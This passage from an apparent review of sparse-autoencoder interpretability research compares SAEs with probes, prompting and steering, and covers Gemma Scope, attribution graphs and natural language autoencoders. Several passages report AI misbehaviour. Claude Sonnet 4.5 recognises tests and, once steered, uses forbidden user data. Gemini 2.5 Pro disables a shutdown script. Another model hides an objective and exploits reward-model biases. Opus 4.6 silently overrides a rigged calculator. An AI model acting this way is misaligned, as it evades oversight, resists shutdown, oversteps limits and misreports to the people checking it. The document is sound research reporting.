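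These savings don't make a project on the scale of Gemma Scope cheap, but they let a student train an SAE for one layer of a mid-sized model, and a well-funded start-up do the same for a model with a trillion parameters. Cost shuts outsiders out mainly when the work requires wide dictionaries across all the layers of a large model. Outsiders can't train SAEs on Claude or GPT-4 whatever their budget, because the weights aren't public.

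### Models and layers that someone else chose

Researchers who rely on free SAEs also tend to study whatever the makers chose to cover. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at only three of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in the first release, and at three layers of the 9-billion-parameter chat model. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind recommends that most people looking for latents connected to a behaviour use the four layers with the widest selection of SAEs. This is sensible advice for beginners, but it means many independent studies will look at the same four layers.

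The choice of models is narrow as well. Of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's list, 18 are Gemma and 12 are Qwen. If Google's or Alibaba's training methods make their models unusually easy or hard to split into latents, much of the literature will be biased in the same way.

Lack of access to training data is a harder problem for outside researchers. The Qwen team trained its SAEs on text from the company's own pretraining data, and Google DeepMind used the same kind of text that Gemma 3 was trained on. This probably produces better SAEs, but outsiders can't count how often a concept appeared in the data. When a latent for a concept seems to be missing, they can't easily tell whether the model lacks the concept or the concept was rare in the SAE's training data.

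Flaws in a shared release also spread to the research that uses it. Google DeepMind says that Matryoshka training fixed certain flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. A study that got poor results with those SAEs may therefore have measured the limits of an early design more than those of SAEs in general. Researchers who suspect this can train their own alternatives, and some do. David Chanin has five releases on Neuronpedia, including a collection of Matryoshka SAEs and a set for Gemma 4.

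Independent researchers who build SAE suites often run short of labour rather than compute. Kruger's 60 SAEs contain about 2.6 million latents. He had Claude and GPT-4o each label 50 latents per layer, or 3,000 in total, which leaves more than 99.8% unlabelled.

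## Do sparse autoencoders beat cheaper methods on practical tasks?

Usually they don't, at least when researchers already know which concept they want to detect, strengthen or remove. In most comparisons from 2024 and 2025, linear probes, prompts or fine-tuning matched or beat SAEs. SAEs look more useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but fewer studies have compared them with strong alternatives at this.

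These comparisons use downstream tasks, meaning tasks people can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests. Success at a useful task is harder to fake than a low reconstruction error or a high explanation score. But it means little without a good baseline, which is the simpler or less compute-intensive method the SAE has to beat.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

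In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help detect prompts in which a user wants a model's help to do harm. They reasoned that SAEs should already be competitive at something if they were eventually going to serve ambitious goals, such as recognizing a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on out-of-distribution data, meaning prompts unlike those in the training set. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so it can fit many coincidental patterns in the training data. For example, if harmful training prompts happen to end in a bracket more often than harmless ones, the probe can rely on the brackets. A sparse probe uses only a handful of latents. If those latents represent harmful intent and closely related concepts, the probe can fit few such coincidences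 and should work better on new kinds of prompt.

The researchers read the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, where their probes worked most reliably. They labelled each prompt by the user's intent, regardless of whether the model refused. They had 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts from different sources. The out-of-distribution set included harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training set, and innocent requests that looked harmful.

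They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a prompt harmful, which is convenient for comparing methods, but anyone who deploys a probe still has to choose one.

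The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts, meaning it misranked roughly one pair in a thousand. No single SAE latent matched it. The original Gemma Scope SAEs may have lacked latents for chat, so the team fine-tuned them on the model's conversations. The best single latent then came close to the linear probe in some cases, and probes on five or more latents nearly matched it. These probes were almost perfect on in-distribution prompts, but their performance fell more than the linear probe's on out-of-distribution ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

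The linear probe did so well that SAEs had no room to improve on it, so the experiment could only test whether they matched it. The comparison also put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had used SAE latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, then removed those differences before running it. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on them.

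Part of the shortfall came from information that the SAE loses. The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. Performance fell by only about 0.002 on the ordinary test set, but on the out-of-distribution prompts it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The reconstruction error therefore seems to contain some of the information a probe needs for unfamiliar prompts.

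### Probing on 113 datasets

Results on a single task are weak evidence about a general-purpose tool. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They include whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether a headline ran on the front page of a newspaper, which is hard for any probe to predict. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on Google DeepMind's test, so the two studies are not fully independent.

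To build an SAE probe, the researchers ran each training prompt through the model and computed the latents on its last token. For each latent, they subtracted its average value on negative examples from its average on positive ones. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest absolute differences and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

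The researchers wanted to know what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with only the baselines in the pool and once with SAE probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, with each method as an arrow. It guards against the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels admit that they nearly made this mistake themselves. SAEs seemed to be winning on some very noisy datasets, but the advantage vanished when the researchers had to choose a method without looking at the test scores.

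With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit there, so they also tested harder conditions, with as few as two training examples, one class as rare as 5%, or up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. On eight test sets that differed from the training data, for example in the language of the prompts, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

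One of these failures came from a task to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room". A Gemma Scope latent for living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The latent's name, "mentions of living rooms", had seemed right because it was based on English examples.

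Widening the SAE from about 16,000 latents to a million made little difference to probing, so the extra compute brought almost no benefit here. This doesn't refute the case for wide dictionaries, which rests on rare concepts, because most of these tasks involve fairly common ones. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

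*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests how much training contributes by comparing fully trained SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder stays at or near its random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing with a single latent in only 21 of 30, and at changing the model's behaviour in 20 of 30. With three training runs of each version, these tests could easily miss a modest difference, so the 19 results that weren't significant don't show that training is useless. But a clear improvement in reconstruction often brought no clear improvement on a task.

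### Anthropic's small advantage

The best result for SAE probes came from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary experiments on distinguishing harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They tested an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, using a million-latent SAE for Sonnet.

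Classifiers on SAE latents did about as well as classifiers on raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by a language model, but did worse on prompts written by people. SAEs had their clearest advantage when the researchers translated the model-written prompts into several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64. The SAE classifier then had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This SAE was specialized for biology, which made up 90% of its training mix.

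The advantage depended on max-pooling. Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, rather than only at the last token, so that a single dangerous phrase early on would still count. They also took the highest value of each entry of the raw activations across all tokens. This was probably unfair to the raw activations. A latent is supposed to stand for one concept, so its maximum is meaningful, but a single entry of a raw activation usually has no clear meaning, and a vector made of the highest entries from different tokens doesn't describe any of those tokens.

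Kantamneni and colleagues tried a stronger baseline, called an attention-pooled probe. If x_t is the activation at token t, the probe learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe measures at that token. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the SAE probes raised this to 19.6% against baselines that still used the last token. Adding attention-pooled probes to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%.

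Weak pooling may not explain every result that favours SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE classifiers beat baselines that read only the last token. The survey notes that both this study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues examined pooling, so the presence of pooling alone can't explain why their results differ. Finding the reason would require both studies to use the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier. SAEs may also have an advantage in detecting personal information. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at this, although they lost when all the data was in English.

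### Steering with 500 concepts

Templeton and colleagues had compared latents with steering vectors on only seven concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so in principle each already had its own latent.

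For the methods that need labelled data, the researchers had a language model write text containing each concept and paired it with ordinary replies from Gemma. Each concept had 144 training examples, which together cost less than one cent. The researchers then tested detection, which meant recognizing the concept in new text, and steering, which meant making Gemma work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

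A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A 0 on any rating makes the final score 0. For example, if a model is steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge and asked for a recipe, an answer that only discusses the bridge scores badly.

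The table shows averages over both models and both layers. Difference in means is the ordinary steering vector, computed from average activations. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering. Bag of words uses only word counts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
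|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |

Badly named latents explain most of the SAEs' trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using the training examples instead of the names, they closed about nine-tenths of the gap with the best method. But latents chosen this way were hardly better than counting words, and choosing them required the labelled examples that an SAE was supposed to make unnecessary.

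Using the examples to choose latents did not improve steering. Asking the model to mention the concept scored more than five times as high as either SAE method on this scale. Results varied widely among the simpler methods, however. The difference-in-means vector steered modestly better than SAEs. Linear probes were excellent detectors but steered worse than SAEs, which is possible because a direction that separates two kinds of text isn't necessarily one the model uses to produce them.

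Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal. They suspected that Neuronpedia's labels had hurt the SAEs' results. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They excluded rare tags, as well as latents that had little effect on the model's output. For each forum, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair.

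On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged roughly 0.6 on that model and SAEs less than 0.2. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, they roughly reproduced the poor SAE result from AxBench, so the improvement came mostly from the choice of latents and labels. Filtering latents by their effect on output contributed little, so latents that detected a topic well also tended to be able to produce it.

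This is good evidence that some SAE latents steer well, but the results aren't directly comparable to AxBench's. AxBench chose its concepts first and then looked for a latent for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the latents that best matched any of their tags, which excluded concepts without a good latent. Their tags were also easier to work with, since prompting scored higher on them too, and it still beat the SAEs. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research, where it can confirm what a latent represents.

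### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means removing some of a model's knowledge while leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma chat models. Their baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on unwanted subjects and preserve them on ordinary text.

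The researchers started with a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. A model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, so they kept only the ones it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. That left 172 questions for the older of the two models. They measured side effects with unrelated questions, on subjects such as history and geography, and with the rise in loss on ordinary web text.

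Setting the relevant latents to zero had no useful effect, so Farrell and colleagues had to clamp them to negative values whenever they fired. One latent, for evolution and natural selection, peaked at an activation of about 11 on the test questions. Clamping it to around −20 made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one on a question about antibiotic resistance, with hardly any other damage.

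Removing more knowledge required clamping more latents and did more harm. On Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 20 latents could make the model fail about as many of the target questions as RMU did, but it also made the model fail more unrelated questions. The SAE method appeared to raise the loss on web text less than RMU did. Overall, the researchers judged its side effects to be similar to or larger than RMU's, and concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve. RMU had problems too, since the older model answered "A" to 62% of the questions after treatment. The experiment used small models and, on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with only about 16,000 latents, so it leaves open whether a wider SAE would have contained latents more specific to the target knowledge.

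### Finding what nobody specified

SAEs did better when researchers used them to look for problems in data. Google DeepMind's team found the stray brackets this way. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their SAE classifier relied on a latent for academic formatting instructions, which were more common in the harmless training prompts. They took text that activated this latent and added it to harmful prompts, and both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier then rated nearly all of those prompts harmless. The phrases they found by starting from raw activations were far less effective.

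Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two of their own datasets. One was a standard set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the results differed from a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The other dataset was meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. Its most useful latent responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

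The researchers then found that they hadn't needed an SAE. A logistic regression also flagged the ungrammatical sentences. When they ran the human-or-ChatGPT classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the same flaw. Still, they had found both problems with SAEs first, and Neuronpedia made the work considerably easier. They also suspect that the simpler check would fail if the accidental cue were only the second or third most important one, since a linear probe combines all its cues into one direction.

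Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a general rule to explain the mixed record. SAEs look good on tasks where the goal is to find an unknown concept, and worse on detection, steering and unlearning, which all start with a known concept and act on it. "Unknown" here means that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, someone may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

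There are good reasons to expect this pattern. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a detector built on it starts at a disadvantage. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a prompt is hard to beat at steering. But an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts, which prompts and probes do not. Peng and colleagues made this distinction after the results were in, however, and they acknowledge that SAEs have had some recent successes with known concepts.

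Their main example of discovery is a method for generating hypotheses about collections of text, which Movva and others, including some of the same authors, introduced earlier in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. First, a language model turns each document into a single vector, and an SAE splits that vector into latents. A statistical model then picks the latents that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline. Finally, a language model compares documents that strongly activate each chosen latent with documents that don't, and writes a hypothesis in plain words. The 2026 study changes the second step so that researchers can account for other variables they specify. For example, they could study what makes a headline popular among articles on the same topic.

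The SAE's latents represented topics such as protests, economic inequality and cats in news headlines. In speeches in the US Congress, they included tax cuts for the wealthy and complaints that Congress was doing nothing. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the idea to AI-written text and reports that the cues it uncovers make strong classifiers. People can read these cues, which helps them notice when a detector has learned something trivial, such as a full stop at the end.

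SAEs in this kind of work only have to suggest hypotheses that other data can confirm or refute, not find a model's true features. A false lead wastes some time. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one participant doubted that SAEs were the best source even of hypotheses. Methods that need only a model's text can also suggest explanations, and they don't require training a large dictionary first.

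An auditing game at Anthropic gave some support to that doubt. Sam Marks and his colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged other researchers to find it. Google DeepMind later counted the extraction of this objective among the successes of SAEs, but Marks pointed out that semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning to a query, had proved a good baseline. The players had a dataset in which a small share of the documents came from the training that instilled the objective, and Google DeepMind described those documents as obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for them. Real developers would often have their own training data to search, but a harmful goal might not come from documents that look suspicious.

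### Does losing to a probe count against SAEs?

Marks also objected to how Google DeepMind had interpreted its test on harmful requests. In an exchange with Nanda, who leads the team there, he argued that sparse probing doesn't show whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not give better probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so a negative result could mean that this idea is wrong rather than that SAEs are flawed.

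A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post had argued more concretely that some tasks may require a concept that the model doesn't represent as a direction at the chosen layer, or at any layer. Others may break down into so many basic features that a probe limited to a few latents has to leave some out. In both cases, an ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. A respondent conceded that using one layer for every task could favour ordinary probes, but said a big effect would be surprising.

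Nanda answered that if SAEs are justified on practical grounds, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had done slightly worse than probes. A large gap suggested to him that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor. He added that the probing result was only one of several reasons his team gave SAE research a lower priority.

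Marks is right that a sparse probe's failure has several possible causes. His objection applies less well to the probes Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's full reconstruction. Those probes could use every active latent and still lost 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. Information missing from the SAE can explain that loss, but the limit on the number of concepts can't.

The two also drew different lessons from strong baselines. When a method that has nothing to do with interpretability wins, Marks thinks people should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole, not only of SAEs. He counts linear probes as such a method when people use them only as classifiers and never examine the directions they find. He would rather test SAEs where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. His example is a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies and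 relies partly on their gender. A person can read the names of the SAE's latents and switch off the ones about gender, without any labelled data on gender. A simple baseline that deletes gendered words later did well on this task too, which made Marks less confident that the approach would work on harder cases. Another participant questioned whether such data would often be missing, because anyone willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put it into collecting the data instead.

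### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of tests

A situation much like the one Marks described arose in 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. More convincing tests are hard to build because the model can often recognize text written by another language model.

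Anthropic's researchers used SAEs to see what had changed during training. They found that latents related to evaluations, including one for fake or suspicious content, had become more active on test scenarios. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that they then steered the model against awareness of being tested, using both SAE latents and vectors from contrasting sentences, such as one calling what follows a fictional scenario and one calling it real.

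Steering made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and it behaved worse. In one scenario in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the latent for suspicious content suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Google DeepMind puts the overall rate of misaligned behaviour under steering at roughly 8%. Even then, Anthropic found that the model behaved at least comparably to its predecessors, and typically better.

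Google DeepMind reports that the most effective method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, rather than SAE directions. The team says that while working on SAEs in 2024, it would have expected SAE directions to work better for such an abstract concept. They also required a dictionary trained on a frontier model, while the steering vector required two short prompts. The researchers did use the SAE to see which concepts had grown more active, without having to specify those concepts in advance.

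Steering with either kind of direction doesn't cleanly measure what the model would do if it believed a test was real. A vector meant to remove the model's awareness of being tested might also contain something related to misbehaviour, and so cause some of the misbehaviour it appears to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but considers it important to check. To see whether the latents mattered without steering, Anthropic took ten responses to each of 100 test prompts. Among responses that didn't mention being in a test, the latents predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly.

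## What did the laboratories cut back, and what did they keep?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped prioritizing better SAEs by the time Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the change in March 2025, in the post that reported their results on harmful requests. Anthropic kept using SAEs while it developed other compute-heavy methods, and OpenAI tried building models that might not need a dictionary.

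### The 2025 decision

Google DeepMind cut back fundamental SAE research, which aims to understand SAEs and design better ones. Smith and colleagues said the team would explore other directions "for the moment", including model diffing (comparing versions of a model to see what changed), models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. They wanted to keep SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring behaviour that nobody can explain. They said they didn't think SAEs were useless and weren't committing to giving them up.

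They also thought transcoders and crosscoders were unlikely to be a major advance soon, and perhaps ever. They speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs. They thought such a large investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which they no longer expected.

Smith and colleagues found their own probing result disheartening, but it would not have changed their plans by itself. Other groups had also reported disappointing results with probing, steering and unlearning, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The clear successes mostly involved discovery, or simple concepts such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). Smith and colleagues conceded that no single failure proves much, because nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs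 best, but they argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

The team also listed flaws in the SAEs themselves. Besides absorption, SAEs can miss concepts entirely, merge concepts that should be separate into one latent (composition), or have a latent that fails to activate on many examples of its concept (low sensitivity). The team doubted that anyone could fix all of these flaws. It also doubted that a model has one true set of concepts for an SAE to find.

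The team could return to SAE research if it saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or significant progress on the core flaws. Smith and colleagues recommended that people still working on SAEs put less effort into lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They preferred that researchers take a known flaw, find its cause and check that a change fixes it, and gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. They also asked whether someone could train acceptable SAEs at much lower cost, or get similar results from another clustering method.

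How much the decision should matter to other researchers depends on what they wanted from SAEs. Marks thought that people hoping for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to change their minds. He had never relied on that hope and already treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms. He also thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

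### Simple methods first

In December 2025 the team set out a general method for choosing research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled spending the first half of 2024 trying to improve SAE metrics without knowing whether the improvements helped anyone. He didn't think he had "learned that much" in that time, but said he learned more once the team started asking what SAEs could do.

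Researchers following the new method start with a safety problem they expect to matter for very advanced AI, such as a model behaving well only because it detects that it is being tested. They pick an objective task on today's models, called a proxy task, that tracks progress on that problem. They first try simple methods such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. They can still do curiosity-driven work, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable.

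The team had applied this approach to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Researchers had given the model a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They did not go on to train a dictionary or examine any activations.

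This is a good way to avoid wasting effort, but it favours questions that researchers can already test. One critic replied that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its eventual uses. Google DeepMind's researchers partly agreed, and disagreed among themselves about how much undirected work the field needs. But they argued that researchers enjoy such work and therefore already do too much of it.

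A later criticism was that these rules put interpretability at a disadvantage. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but the results have to compete with those of methods that only read the model's outputs. A project could teach researchers something true about a model and still lose that comparison. The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example through Anthropic's auditing game or by checking a prediction that the explanation could get wrong. This works for explanations specific enough to make predictions, but it helps less when an explanation is still half-formed, as most were when SAE research began.

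### Why Gemma Scope 2 came out anyway

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after Nanda's talk, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which used about five times as much storage as the first set. The reversal was less sharp than it looks from the timing, because the technical paper by McDougall and colleagues is dated 16 September and describes the dictionaries as already trained. Much of the work therefore came before the December statement, though the work, or at least the writing, still came after the March decision.

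McDougall and colleagues justify the release by citing a surge in studies that use SAEs to examine model behaviour and trace circuits, the chains of internal steps that produce an answer. They say they are interested in debugging strange behaviour and in large-scale circuit analysis, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". A laboratory can believe, without contradiction, that redesigning a tool is now a poor use of its researchers' time and that supplying the existing one is worthwhile, especially when outside groups can't afford to make their own.

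Based on its March experiments, the team also fine-tuned the SAEs for the chat models on those models' own replies. The paper's open problems include finding practical tasks on which SAEs can be compared with simple baselines, and comparing SAE steering with ordinary steering vectors.

The team had narrowed its SAE research but not ended it, because supplying the tool still required some research on the method. McDougall and colleagues found a new way to build multi-layer dictionaries. They also added a penalty on latents that fire too often, and found that a strong version could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They fine-tuned some SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. The release also included transcoders for every layer, although the March post had been pessimistic about transcoders too.

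### Anthropic traces circuits

Anthropic published its next large project within days of Google DeepMind's March announcement. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents in earlier layers contribute to latents in later ones and to the model's next word.

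To draw a graph, researchers run the model on one prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They then hold those patterns fixed and replace the MLPs with the transcoder, adding an error term to correct its mistakes. With the attention patterns fixed, they can calculate the direct effect of one latent on another by simple multiplication. Suppose a latent has strength 3 and adds the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a later latent's encoder reads the direction (1, 0). The link between them is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A single prompt produces a vast number of links, so the researchers remove those that matter least to the output.

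In one experiment, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The graph showed that latents for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that it had chosen a rhyme in advance and written towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs don't explain why the model attended to particular words. McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested part of the case for cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 1B. On an example prompt, they found that a cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than a set of single-layer ones to account for the same share of the model's output. Using fewer latents makes the graphs easier to read, but the comparison didn't test whether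 people draw more accurate conclusions from them.

### Describing activations in English

By 2026 Anthropic was also training language models to describe activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its summary for general readers, says that SAEs and attribution graphs had taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because people still have to interpret their outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method in detail. Kantamneni had earlier led the study that tested SAE probes on 113 datasets.

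A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation and z the description, training reduces the average value of

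‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. This is the same squared error that an SAE minimizes, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of latent strengths.

The reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary regression. Text changes in whole words, so the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to better reconstructions. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never encountered an activation in its prompt, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to imagine what a model reading the text would be thinking about. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to 60–80% for the NLAs in the study.

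The method helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case where it replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

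Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs in a version of the auditing game, in which an AI agent had to discover why a modified Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. The model had learned from invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and it was exploiting those biases. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success in any setting. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

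The comparison favoured the NLA in one respect. Neither method was trained on the invented documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the model that had learned from them, so some of its output could have come from what that model had already learned rather than from the activation. The result also depended on the layer. Anthropic placed the study's main NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model. NLAs trained at that layer mentioned specific habits but not reward-model bias, so an auditor who used only that layer might have missed the cause.

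### Can the descriptions be trusted?

NLAs often invent details. Given a passage about Korean history, one named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no comparable record of what the model was thinking.

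A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the training score only compares two vectors, so a description could identify an activation without saying anything accurate about its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a closely related method by Chalnev picked out the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The descriptions used to initialize a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can also have a large effect on what it later claims. In the same paper, only 0.7% of the claims from an NLA initialized on implausible descriptions were judged plausible, compared with 7.6% for the original.

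Anthropic's researchers have tried to check NLA descriptions with other tools. In one test of Opus 4.6, they rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE latents provided a second, more mechanical source of evidence that supported this. In the graph, a latent for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

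### What an NLA costs

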